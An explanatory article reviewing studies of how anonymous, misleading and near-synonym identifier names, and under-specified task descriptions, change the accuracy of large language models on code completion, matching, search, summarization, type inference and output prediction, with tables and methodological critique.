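# How variable names and unclear task descriptions affect code written by large language models

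## What names and task descriptions contribute to a program

A large language model is a computer system that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is source code, so these models can also write and edit programs. They work partly from the names programmers have given to the parts of a program and from the description of what the program has to do. The computer that runs the finished program treats a variable's name as an arbitrary label and does not use the description. But a model's programs can get worse when names are uninformative or misleading, or when the description leaves out a requirement.

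### Identifiers and consistent renaming

An identifier is a name that a programmer chooses for a variable, parameter, function, class or file. Identifiers make up a large part of any program, though estimates depend on the language and on what is counted. *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* cites a count of about 33% of the tokens (separate words and symbols) in Eclipse, a large programming tool. For C programs, *Identifier names chosen to hold the same information*, a post on the blog The Shape of Code, gives 29% of tokens and around 40% of characters, with comments included in the total. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) puts the share of characters at almost 70%.

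A programming language needs these names only to tell one thing from another. The online textbook OpenDSA's *Alpha-Conversion* has a function f(x) that returns 2 + x − y * x. If x were called `time` or `t` throughout, the function would do the same thing. Consistent renaming means replacing a name everywhere it refers to the same thing. It is the simplest behaviour-preserving change, a term for any rewriting of code that leaves its outputs and effects the same.

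The rule has two parts. First, a renaming must change the name at one binding, which is the place where the program introduces it (a parameter list, an assignment, a function definition), and at every reference to that binding, but nowhere else. The same spelling in another function may belong to a different variable. In Python, each use of a name refers to the nearest enclosing part of the program that binds it, according to the Python documentation's *Execution model*, so an editor's find-and-replace can break a program that a consistent renaming would leave intact. Second, the new name must not already be in use there. Suppose that y in the textbook's function has the value 3, set somewhere outside. Then f(12) is 2 + 12 − 36, or −22. Renaming x to y makes the function return 2 + y − y * y, which for 12 is −130, because the parameter has captured the y that used to mean 3. OpenDSA suggests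 the safe habit of choosing a name that does not occur in the function's body.

Renaming can break a program when code outside the part being edited depends on the name. A program that calls a function from an external library must use the library's name for it, so renaming only the call causes an error in Python. Python also lets a caller name a parameter, as in `f(x=12)`, and the function's author then cannot rename `x` without breaking that call. Hastings, Galindo Salgado and colleagues (2018), in *PEP 570*, gave this as one reason for a new notation that stops callers from using parameter names. Code can also inspect its own names. The Python documentation describes `getattr`, which looks up part of an object from a string, and `locals`, which returns the current variables with their names as keys. A renaming tool that changes identifiers but not strings will break code that depends on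 the two matching.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) test language models by renaming identifiers. They change only names that the code sample itself defines, leave out boundary cases, and check that the program's parsed structure is identical apart from the names. When they rename a function that a test has to call, they update the test to call the new name.

### One function under three sets of names

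The function below counts the loans whose due date has passed.

```python
def count_overdue(due_dates, today):
    total = 0
    for due_date in due_dates:
        if due_date < today:
            total += 1
    return total
```

With anonymous names, placeholders that carry no meaning, it becomes:

```python
def func0(var0, var1):
    var2 = 0
    for var3 in var0:
        if var3 < var1:
            var2 += 1
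    return var2
```

With misleading names, which are meaningful but suggest something other than what the code does, it might become:

```python
def highest_score(scores, minimum):
    best = 0
    for score in scores:
        if score < minimum:
            best += 1
    return best
```

A compiler or interpreter, the software that turns source code into something a machine can run, gets the same information from all three, namely which occurrences of a name refer to the same variable. All three return 2 when given the list 3, 8, 12 and the number 10.

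A reader understands the purpose of the first version almost at once. With some tracing, the reader can tell that the second counts the items smaller than its second argument, but nothing in it shows that the items are dates. A reader of the third is likely to expect 12, the highest score in the list, and will notice the problem only by reading the loop.

Small experiments suggest that programmers rely on names too, so human readers are not a neutral standard for comparison. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, nine professional developers tried to understand six pieces of production code, some with the original names and some with single letters. The original names gave no significant advantage in three of the six, because they were poor or even misleading. In the thesis behind that experiment, Avidan concluded that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones and can cause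 readers to make errors.

A language model receives names, keywords and punctuation as one sequence of tokens. It may follow the code's logic or rely on the names, and a correct answer on ordinary code does not show which, because the two usually agree. *NatGen* (2022), a method for training code models, builds on the distinction between a formal channel, which compilers and interpreters use, and a natural channel of variable names and comments, which people use. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between structure and naming. Renaming is convenient for researchers because it changes the natural channel without changing the formal one.

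### Why models learn from names

Ordinary training pushes a model towards using names because they help it predict code. The model is trained to give a high probability to each token that actually comes next in a real text, and in real code the names mostly fit what the code does. For example, a comparison with `today` is likely after the line `def count_overdue(due_dates, today):`, while `def func0(var0, var1):` gives much less information about what follows.

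Researchers measured how predictable code is well before today's models existed. *On the Naturalness of Software* hypothesized that the programs people actually write are "mostly simple and rather repetitive", and so have statistical regularities that software tools can exploit. The researchers tested this with n-gram models, which predict a token from the few tokens before it. A 4-gram model, for example, uses counts of how often each candidate followed the previous three tokens in its training text. They scored each model by cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ p over all tokens in a new text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A score of 8 bits equals the uncertainty of choosing among 256 equally likely tokens, and 2 bits equals that of choosing among four.

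English texts measured just under 8 bits with the longest sequences. Ten Java projects were lower, in some cases under 2 bits. Much of that gap is due to punctuation and keywords, and without them code is only slightly more predictable than English. Java's grammar does not fully explain the difference, because a model trained on one project always predicted held-out code from that project better than it predicted the other nine. Each project has its own vocabulary and habits, and the model had learned some of them even though all comments had been removed.

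Allamanis and colleagues attribute this regularity to programming being partly communication. Developers prefer to write and read familiar code because it is easier to understand and maintain.

Programmers often choose different names for the same idea. *How Developers Choose Names*, by Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 334 people named things in given programming scenarios, and any two of them were unlikely to choose the same name. The 21 naming questions drew an average of 53 distinct names each, according to a count in The Shape of Code. For the state of an elevator door, the answers included `door_state`, `is_door_open` and `is_closed`. The last two hold the same information with true and false swapped, so a reader can tell from the name which convention the code follows. A model can usefully learn a loose association between words and behaviour, but that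 association has to hold across considerable ordinary variation in naming.

Associating names with behavior usually helps. If a program calls `send_invoice(customer)` and the model has not read the file that defines it, the name is the best available evidence of what the call does, and ignoring it would make the model a worse programmer. Shen and colleagues are concerned with whether models rely on names too heavily when the names are absent or contradict the code, but they do not ask models to ignore names.

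### Two different demands

Experiments on names and experiments on task descriptions require the model to do different things, although they use the same method. Researchers change some words in the prompt, the text they give to the model, and count how many more programs fail.

If a model is asked to repair a bug in `count_overdue` and the request states completely what the function should do, consistently renaming the local variables changes none of the requirements. A repair that was correct before is still correct once it uses the new names. So if the model succeeds with one set of names and fails with the other, either the names affected it when they should not have, or the difference is due to chance.

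A task specification is all the information a model receives about what the program must do: the prose, the signature (a function's name and parameters), constraints, examples and surrounding code. Changing the specification can leave the correct answer undetermined. For example, "Count the overdue loans" leaves open whether a loan due today is overdue. This is called under-specification, which means that the specification omits a requirement the correct program must meet. A program with `<` and one with `<=` both fit the sentence, but a test that includes a loan due today will accept only one. Picking the other is not a reasoning error, and a more capable model could not recover the missing fact either. The model can guess the more usual reading, state its assumption, or ask.

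A specification is opaque when it is vague, incomplete, disguised or garbled. Some opaque specifications are not under-specified and still determine what the program should do. A request full of typing errors may do this, as may a sorting problem written as a story about a librarian. In these cases a wrong program is an error, just as it is after variables are renamed.

A name can be part of the specification, so an experiment labeled as testing one of the two demands may also test the other. In one of their tests, Shen and colleagues withhold the English description and ask the model to complete a function from only its signature and the first part of its body. Replacing `count_overdue` with `func0` there also removes a statement of the goal. They acknowledge that tasks of this sort can legitimately reward the information in names. For any such result, it is reasonable to check whether a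 careful programmer could still work out the one right answer from the renamed text alone. If not, part of the lower score comes from missing information and is weak evidence of how well the model reads code.

### Counting passes, failures and changes

Researchers measure these effects on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic checks. Several recur in this field:

- HumanEval has 164 short Python functions, which the model writes from a signature and a description.
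- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems and adds new ones over time, so that some are too recent for a model to have trained on.
- ClassEval has 100 tasks that each require a whole Python class, meaning a group of functions that share data.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub, screened by people, which the model resolves by editing the project's existing code.

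The usual score is Pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's first program passes all the tests. Having the model write several programs per task gives a steadier estimate of this score. If c of n programs pass, c/n estimates the chance that a first attempt at that task would pass, and the average of c/n over all tasks estimates Pass@1.

A Pass@1 figure is a total, and totals can hide a lot. Imagine 100 tasks on which a model scores 70% with the original names and 70% after renaming. It looks as if the names made no difference, but the tasks could divide like this:

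| | Passes after renaming | Fails after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with original names | 58 | 12 |
| Fails with original names | 12 | 18 |

Twelve tasks went from pass to fail and twelve from fail to pass, so the total stayed the same even though the outcome changed on 24 of the 100 tasks. The unchanged average doesn't help a user whose program is one of the twelve that now fail.

The new names may not have caused all 24 changes. Models normally choose each token partly at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a good program on one run and a bad one on the next. For example, a model might always pass 50 of the 100 tasks, always fail 10, and pass each of the other 40 half the time, for an average score of 70%. If a researcher ran the original prompts twice, each of the 40 uncertain tasks would have a one-in-four chance of going from pass to fail and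 the same chance of going from fail to pass. That would produce about ten changes in each direction without any renaming, close to the twelve in each direction in the table. Running each version once can't show how many changes are due to chance, so a researcher also has to run the unchanged prompt repeatedly.

Chance also affects the totals. In the same example, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 4.5 tasks, so a drop of four points after a single run of each version is weak evidence. Setting the model's temperature to zero makes it choose the most probable token every time. This removes most of the randomness, although commercial services can still return different answers to the same prompt. A temperature of zero also leaves only one answer per task, and on a borderline task any small change to the prompt might change whether that answer is correct.

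Because the same tasks appear in both conditions, researchers can compare them in pairs. McNemar's test ignores tasks whose outcome stayed the same and checks whether the rest changed in one direction more often than chance would explain. If 12 tasks went from pass to fail and 12 from fail to pass, there is no imbalance. If 18 went from pass to fail and only 6 the other way, an imbalance at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The test detects only a net loss or gain, so detecting a renaming that breaks some programs and fixes equally many others requires the repeated baseline.

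Shen and colleagues use McNemar's test in one of their experiments. Elsewhere they examine programs that were correct under the original names and wrong after renaming, and they note that selecting cases this way does not remove sampling variation. Some of those programs might also have failed on a second try with the original names. Le and colleagues asked models to predict the output of renamed programs, ran every sample five times and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces random variation in each program's score, but their filtered set still had only 37 programs from ClassEval, so each one accounts for 2.7 percentage points.

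## Names that say nothing and names that mislead

Anonymous names remove a clue the model could use, and misleading names replace it with a false one. If a model does worse under misleading names than under anonymous ones, by more than chance would explain, the false clue is the likely cause, because the program's logic is identical in both versions. Shen and colleagues organised their experiments around this comparison, using a test framework called Face/Off that gives a model the same program under several sets of names. The drop in performance from original to anonymous names estimates how much the true names helped, and any further drop under misleading names estimates how much the false ones hurt.

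### How Face/Off changes the names

The anonymous version uses placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`. For the misleading version, which the paper calls "confusing", the researchers replace a program's identifiers with those of a randomly chosen donor program. They match identifiers by kind and order of appearance, so the first variable gets the donor's first variable name. Where the dataset sorts its programs into classes, the donor comes from a different class. The researchers did not require each donor to differ in meaning, so a borrowed name may occasionally fit. A milder version replaces identifiers with similar ones chosen with the help of CodeBERT, a code model from 2020.

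An "anonymous" program still contains some meaningful words, because names from outside the snippet, such as those of library functions, stay as they were.

The study has four main tasks:

- Code completion: the model receives the start of a function and writes the rest.
- Matching: the model answers yes or no to whether a description fits a piece of code.
- Code search: the model ranks many pieces of code against a description.
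- Summarization: the model describes a piece of code in one sentence.

The completion problems come from HumanEval. The other three tasks use 600 samples from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source functions with their documentation.

The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 for completion, matching and summarization. All four date from 2024, more than two years before the study appeared, and the best models of late 2026 are much better at programming. The effects may run in the same direction in those newer models, but there is little reason to expect them to be the same size.

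### Completing a half-written function

This task omits the English description. The researchers used only HumanEval problems with long enough solutions and cut each solution at a random point. The table shows Pass@1 in percent.

| Model | Original names | Similar names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.93 | 61.42 | 65.35 | 55.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.20 | 52.28 | 58.26 | 40.94 |
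| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22 | 83.07 | 89.37 | 57.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.19 | 76.38 | 83.85 | 73.22 |

Anonymous names had little effect on scores. Three models lost between 1.6 and 4.3 percentage points, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 gained about three. Misleading names lowered every model's score by 11 to 29 percentage points, or 17% to 34% of its original value.

Judging by the percentages, about 127 of HumanEval's 164 problems remained after filtering. On that estimate, GPT-3.5-turbo solved two fewer problems with anonymous names, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved four more. Two runs of the same prompts could easily differ by that much, so the gain is not good evidence that anonymous names help DeepSeek-Coder-V2. With misleading names, the models solved between 14 and 37 fewer problems, which is hard to attribute to chance.

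Surprisingly, near-synonyms hurt performance more than anonymous names did for all four models. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.38% with near-synonyms and 83.85% with `var0`. Shen and colleagues hypothesise that a near-synonym may bring in associations that a neutral placeholder lacks. They also point out that the renamed identifiers are a small part of the model's input. The arithmetic, constants and data flow remain, and a model may recognise a public benchmark problem from them.

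The function's name is part of the specification here, so a false name gives the model two conflicting instructions, one from the name and one from the unfinished code. A programmer might reasonably ask which to follow. The drop in the last column therefore shows that models often follow the name, but not that they cannot read the code.

### From mean absolute deviation to odd and even numbers

One of the failures shows what siding with the name looks like. The original problem asks for the mean absolute deviation of a list, which is the average distance of the numbers from their mean. The model sees this beginning:

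```python
def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers: list[float]) -> float:
    mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

GPT-3.5-turbo finishes it correctly by averaging the absolute differences between each number and `mean`. It also succeeds with `func0`, `para0` and `var0`. Under borrowed names the same beginning becomes:

```python
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
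```

The second line still computes a mean but stores it in a variable misleadingly called `even_count`. GPT-3.5-turbo's continuation overwrites that value with the number of even items in the list. It then subtracts this number from the list's length to get the number of odd items, and returns the absolute difference between the two counts. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 1.0, because the mean is 2.5 and the distances from it are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1.0. The generated program returns 0 because the list has two even numbers and two odd ones.

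The paper is inconsistent about what the model saw in this case. According to the method section, it saw only the signature and the first part of the body, but the figure also lists a worked example as input, with exactly this list and the result 1.0. If the model had the example, its program contradicts a stated requirement and is clearly wrong. If it did not, the surprising result is the correct program for the anonymous version. Nothing in `func0` and an average indicates that the function should compute the mean absolute deviation, which is 1.0 here, rather than the variance, which is 1.25, so a model that got it right must have guessed or remembered the answer.

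Shen and colleagues also swapped two of the program's names, so that the function became `mean` and the variable holding the mean became `mean_absolute_deviation`. GPT-3.5-turbo immediately returned the variable, which gives 2.5. They take this as a sign that the model interpreted the variable through its new name. But returning the mean also fits the function's new name, so the case doesn't show which name influenced the model. They present the whole example as an illustration and make no claim about how often such errors happen.

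### A completion experiment on smaller models

*Variable Naming Impact on AI Code Completion* (Yakubov, 2025) found a larger drop in accuracy from uninformative names. It tested eight models from the Llama and Qwen families on 500 Python examples, each written in seven naming schemes. The models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training, whose count is a rough measure of its size). Completions matched the reference exactly 34.2% of the time with descriptive names and 16.6% of the time with obfuscated names.

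That is a loss of about half, whereas the models in Face/Off lost almost nothing under anonymous names. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. Face/Off runs the finished program against tests, while Yakubov compares the completion's text with a reference. An exact match can require the model to guess any new name that the reference introduces. A model can guess `total_price` but not `x7`, so a completion that works may still count as a miss. Yakubov's measure of similarity in meaning fell much less, from 0.874 to 0.802. Among the Llama models, the same measure ranged from 0.743 at 1 billion parameters to 0.898 at 7 billion, so model size made about twice as much difference as the choice between the best and worst names.

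The design has other weaknesses. A single model, Magistral Small, wrote the 500 examples, did the renaming and judged the similarity in meaning. Any bias toward its own descriptive style could affect all three steps. The code is synthetic, and all the tested models are small. None of the seven schemes uses misleading names, so the experiment measures only the effect of removing useful information.

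### Matching, search and summaries

In the matching task, half of the descriptions fit the code and half belong to something unrelated, so a model that always answered "no" would score 50%. Accuracy fell for every model in Face/Off, and it fell further under misleading names than under anonymous ones:

| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.27 | 67.61 | 57.16 |
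| Llama 3 70B | 93.96 | 87.56 | 70.61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.52 | 85.26 | 73.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.26 | 79.73 | 67.89 |

Most of the new errors came from models rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 57% of the correct descriptions under the original names but only 15% under misleading ones, and it still rejected nearly all the wrong ones. Llama 3 also accepted 18% of the wrong descriptions under misleading names, compared with none under the original names.

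The paper gives two different values for GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy under anonymous names. The main results list 67.61%, as above, but a later table, on names defined outside the snippet, lists 71.46%, the figure the main results give for similar names. The order of the conditions is the same with either value, but the size of each drop in accuracy changes. With the first value, losing the true names lowered accuracy by about 11 points and false names lowered it by another 10. With the second, the drops are 7 and 14 points.

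That later table also reports a control for the test of outside names. The test required an extra line that gives the outside object a local name, so the researchers measured the effect of inserting code that does nothing while keeping every original name. This insertion cut GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 78.27% to 64.00%, while the other three models lost less than one point. GPT-3.5-turbo seems to be fragile under many kinds of edit, so its large drops after renaming are weaker evidence about names in particular. Moving the outside names away from the places that use them lowered all four models' accuracy by a further two to four points, compared with anonymous code that had the same kind of insertion.

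For code search, the study used models that turn code and text into lists of numbers and rank the code by similarity to the query. The score is mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all queries of 1 for a correct result in first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, given here as a percentage. CodeBERT fell from 93.05 with the original names to 72.77 with anonymous ones and 37.06 with misleading ones. OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 fell from 91.48 to 72.15 and 47.21. These losses are the largest in the study and perhaps the least surprising, because this kind of search has no step in which the model works through the code before answering.

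An earlier experiment found much less difference between the two kinds of bad name. *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested GraphCodeBERT, a successor to CodeBERT that also learns how data moves between variables. The experiment replaced names with random strings or with names shuffled from elsewhere in the code, so that a sorting function might be called `aes_encryption`. Replacing all the names lowered the model's Java search score from 70.36 to 17.42 with random strings and 17.03 with shuffled names. Shuffled names were worse on average, but in this case by less than half a point. In Face/Off, GraphCodeBERT scored 79.81 with anonymous names and 45.82 with misleading ones.

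Training is a likely reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each renamed dataset, so a model tested on shuffled names had already seen thousands of them in training and could have learned to discount them. The Face/Off models were trained on ordinary code, where names are mostly reliable, and then tested on false ones. If this is right, false names do harm mainly because training on reliable names teaches models to rely on them.

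The summarization scores are harder to interpret. They use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording of a human-written description reappears, in the same order, in the model's summary. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 17.81 to 14.44 with anonymous names and 13.73 with misleading ones, so most of the loss came from removing the true names. The other models also scored lowest with misleading names. But a summary can lose points just by using different words from the description, and good identifiers tend to contain the description's words. When Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo programs whose tokens, including the true names, were in random order, its summaries scored 15.04, about the same as the 14.97 for intact programs with anonymous names. That similarity reflects how ROUGE-L works more than how well the model reads code.

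The researchers used the same measure to test which names matter most. They replaced one randomly chosen identifier in each snippet and grouped the results by its role. The average score was 16.78 when they replaced a function name, 18.49 for a parameter and 19.03 for a local variable. Function names appeared only about 1.1 times per snippet, compared with 3.3 for parameters, so frequency does not explain the order. A function's name usually sums up the whole function, as a one-sentence summary must. Wang and colleagues found a similar order in Python code search. Replacing the names of defined functions with random strings lowered the score from 68.17 to 55.43, compared with 59.8 for variable names and 65.61 for the names of called functions. Names in different roles also differ in their position in the code and their scope, and neither study separates these factors.

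### Whether errors follow the borrowed names

Models might score lower under misleading names because code whose names clash with its operations is unlike anything in their training data, rather than because the names mislead them. If the names do mislead a model, its wrong answers should resemble the program that the names came from.

Shen and colleagues tested this by showing each model code with borrowed names and asking it to choose between the true description and the donor's description. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how often each model picked the true description.

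| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell the most, to 52.39%, but a model that was guessing would score about the same, so this result doesn't show whether the borrowed names misled it. The other three models were right almost every time with anonymous names, so the code without its local names was enough to identify the true description. When the same code had borrowed names, they picked the donor's description for 21% to 27% of the programs. The loss of the original names can't explain these errors, which are direct evidence that the borrowed names misled the models.

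These models also picked the true description for roughly three programs in four, so the names influenced their answers but did not fully determine them. Summaries written under borrowed names were likewise closer to the true description than to the donor's, though they resembled the donor's more than a random unrelated one. Warnings and examples in the prompt, and training on anonymous code, reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

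### When nearby code gives the answer

Shen and colleagues call their finding "lexical overemphasis", meaning that models give names too much weight compared with the program's structure. Since attention to names can legitimately help with the main tasks, the researchers added a task in which the name is unnecessary to support the claim that models give names too much weight.

The task is type inference, which means working out what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number, a piece of text or a list. The researchers selected 317 variables from 217 Python projects in which the surrounding code settles the type. A variable that starts out as `[]`, for instance, holds a list whatever its name is. They removed comments and annotations that would give the type away and asked the model to choose among 15 types. Then they changed the name of that one variable, either to a placeholder or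 to a real name that usually goes with a different type. Accuracy was as follows, in percent:

| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Anonymous | 88.3 | 79.5 | 90.2 |
| Misleading | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

None of the differences from the original name was statistically significant. The only significant difference was between the two renamed versions for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 5.4 points higher with the misleading name than with the anonymous one.

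The type inference control rules out the claim that models follow names whatever the code shows. But the two-description test shows that false names can outweigh the code when a task ordinarily rewards attention to names. The control differs from the main tasks in two ways, which limits how much it can explain. It has easy evidence nearby, and it changes only one name. In the main tasks, the false function name, parameters and variables all come from the same donor and support one another. Either difference, or both, may explain the small effects in type inference.

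Output prediction is useful here because all the names in a function can be changed without changing the correct answer. The model receives a function and an input, and must state exactly what the function returns. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, ran this test on 20 short functions, ten in Python and ten in JavaScript, with many different prompts. Five of their seven models scored below 24% throughout, too low for the comparison to be informative. The other two both write out their reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 63.8% with original names, 64.2% with meaningless ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%, respectively.

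Meaningless names barely affected these two models' scores, while false names lowered them by 10 to 12 points, even though the code and the input fully determined the answer. Code completion showed the same pattern, but there the name might also have been an instruction. These results also suggest that the type-inference result depends on more than whether the code contains the answer. The number of steps may matter too, since reading a type off a nearby assignment takes one step, while predicting an output can mean following a loop through several rounds, with a false name present at every step. This is only a guess, because neither experiment varied the number of steps.

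The effect differed by language. Misleading names lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 58% to 38% in JavaScript, but only from 70% to 65% in Python. Each language had only ten functions, so a few awkward ones could produce this difference, and repeating them under many prompts does not add programs to the sample.

The 20 functions came from an earlier study of 50 computer science students, so the models can be compared with people. The students averaged 40.5% with original names, 38.7% with meaningless ones and 38.0% with misleading ones, which makes them as a group less sensitive to false names than the two better models. With misleading names, beginners dropped from 34% to 26%, while the most experienced group rose from 40% to 56%. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take the rise as a sign that experts depend less on names and more on structure. They may be right, but these were small groups of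 undergraduates, and an improvement under deliberately false names needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also tested whether misleading names make models more confident in their wrong answers, measuring confidence as the probability a model assigns to its own output. In a separate set of 50 programs, average confidence in wrong answers was higher under misleading names than under meaningless ones for 24 programs and lower for 26. A model's confidence would therefore give users little help in catching these errors.

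### Results from newer models

Accurate names can also mislead a model when the code does a familiar task in an unfamiliar way. *Obfuscation Improves AI Code Comprehension?!*, a personal experiment from 2025, tested how well several models could explain correct but roundabout versions of five algorithms, such as one that used Newton's method to calculate a square root. With descriptive names, Claude Opus 4 without step-by-step reasoning often reported nonexistent bugs in two of the programs. It was much more accurate with single-letter names. The author's explanation is that the model had to analyse the code once the names no longer suggested a textbook algorithm.

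The same experiment also showed the opposite effect. On a program that approximates π, DeepSeek-V3 did well with descriptive names and far worse without them, and its vague explanations suggest that it had been relying on the names. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors under any names. Five programs with ten runs each are too few to say which of these results is typical, but they show that an average over many programs could hide large effects in both directions.

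*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) shows that false names can survive in the output of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, even when it has interpreted the code correctly. Guzmán Lorenzo gave the model a JavaScript program that simulates forces between the points of a graph, with false names such as `attraction` for the force that pushes points apart. When the code was readable, though, the model corrected the false names every time, for instance by following the plus and minus signs in the arithmetic. These readable-code tests were exploratory and ran once each, but their results differ clearly from those of 2024 models.

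Guzmán Lorenzo then obfuscated the program by scrambling the order of its steps and moving its names into an encoded table, and asked the model to restore readable code. The false names came back in all eight baseline runs, and in all five runs with a second program, which finds paths through a grid. In 15 of 17 runs on the first program, the model wrote the false name in the code but described the operation correctly in a comment or its explanation. Telling the model to check each name against the mathematics made no difference. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked it to write a fresh implementation instead, the false names mostly disappeared.

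The comments were right, so this was not a failure of comprehension. Someone who asks for the original source back may well want the original names, and the table was the best evidence of what they were. But the restored code gives the user a constant called `attraction` that controls how strongly points repel each other. The program runs as before, but whoever edits it next, person or model, has to notice the contradiction again. The evidence is also thin, since it covers only two programs and one unblinded author both designed the tests and scored the comments.

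## Names as cues for remembered code

A model can answer a question about code correctly by remembering the answer instead of working it out. Benchmark problems and textbook algorithms appear on the web many times, usually under the same few names, so a familiar name may act as a retrieval cue, leading a model to reproduce a program or an output from its training data. Renaming may therefore lower scores partly by removing this cue, even when the code still contains everything needed to work out the answer.

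Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, give an example of what this might look like. They asked a model what a short Java program prints when it calls a function named `binomialCoefficient` with the numbers 3 and 2. The model recognised the binomial coefficient, which is the number of ways to choose two things from three, and answered 3 from the formula without stepping through the loop. Then they gave the function a meaningless name, added code that does nothing and changed the control flow. The model worked through each branch and the loop's single pass, and again answered 3. They changed much more than the name, so the example doesn't show that the name caused the switch. Both methods gave the right answer, which shows why recall is hard to detect from scores.

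The simpler explanation for a drop in performance after renaming is lost information. It predicts a drop only where the original names contain information that is missing from the rest of the prompt, and it predicts no particular pattern in the wrong answers. The recall hypothesis makes two more specific predictions. First, on a slightly changed version of a known problem, a model that relies on memory should sometimes give the answer to the old version, and it should do so less often after renaming. Second, renaming should do more harm on code that appeared often in the training data than on new code of similar difficulty. A drop on tasks where the names contain no needed information also fits the recall hypothesis, but it could equally occur because the new names are distracting or hard to tell apart.

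### An early version of the idea

Even before today's models, researchers suspected that function names trigger memorised code. In *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023) divided each programming problem into three "blocks of influence": the function's name, the description and the worked examples. They changed one or two blocks at a time and counted how many programs still passed. They replaced the function's name with `func` in both the signature and the examples. They removed keywords from the description only if an automatic check found the same information elsewhere in the prompt.

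The problems came from HumanEval and MBPP, a set of about a thousand short Python tasks for beginners. The table shows Pass@1 on HumanEval, in percent, for the strongest model tested and a smaller one.

| Change to the prompt | Codex (second version) | CodeGen-Mono 6B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 26.1 |
| Function name replaced | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| One keyword removed | 36.0 | 18.4 |
| All keywords removed | 37.1 | 13.9 |
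| Examples removed | 41.4 | 20.4 |
| Name replaced, all keywords removed | 24.2 | 11.5 |

Replacing the function's name lowered scores by an average of 19% of their original value across models and both benchmarks. Mouselinos and colleagues took this as confirmation that models memorise code, and that a model that depends on the name copies snippets with the same or a similar name from its training data. The scores alone don't establish that, because a function's name also summarises the task. Removing a single keyword from the description lowered Codex's score more than replacing the name did.

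In one example from Mouselinos and colleagues, the model wrote an incorrect program under the original function name and a correct one under `func`, although they present the first as the success and the second as the failure. The task is to decide whether a number is the sum of exactly four positive even numbers. Under the original name, `is_equal_to_sum_even`, an earlier version of Codex tried combinations of four positive numbers but never checked that they were even. Its program therefore returns True for 4, which is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, while the prompt gives the answer as False. Under `func`, the model's program returns False for odd numbers and for anything below 8, and True for the rest, which is correct apart from a misspelled `return` in the printed version.

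### Four ways to hide a name

*When Names Disappear* is the study that turned the suspicion into a direct test. Le and colleagues took programs from ClassEval and LiveCodeBench and consistently renamed their identifiers under four schemes:

- Anonymous names show only an identifier's role, as in `class1`, `method1` and `var1`.
- Ambiguous names are strings of characters that look alike, so that one name is hard to tell from another.
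- Cross-domain names are real words from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd` and `glucagon_d6`.
- Misleading names include `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up.

They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 or 2025, on two tasks. The first was to summarise the code. GPT-4o scored each summary out of 100 against a reference description.

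| Model | ClassEval classes, original | ClassEval classes, renamed | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Summaries of whole classes lost 11 to 29 points. Summaries of the single methods inside those classes lost less, between 4 and 8 points for three of the models and 21 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o recognised one class as the game Minesweeper when the code had names like `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. Without those names, it described line by line how the code updated a grid and incremented neighbouring cells, and never mentioned a game.

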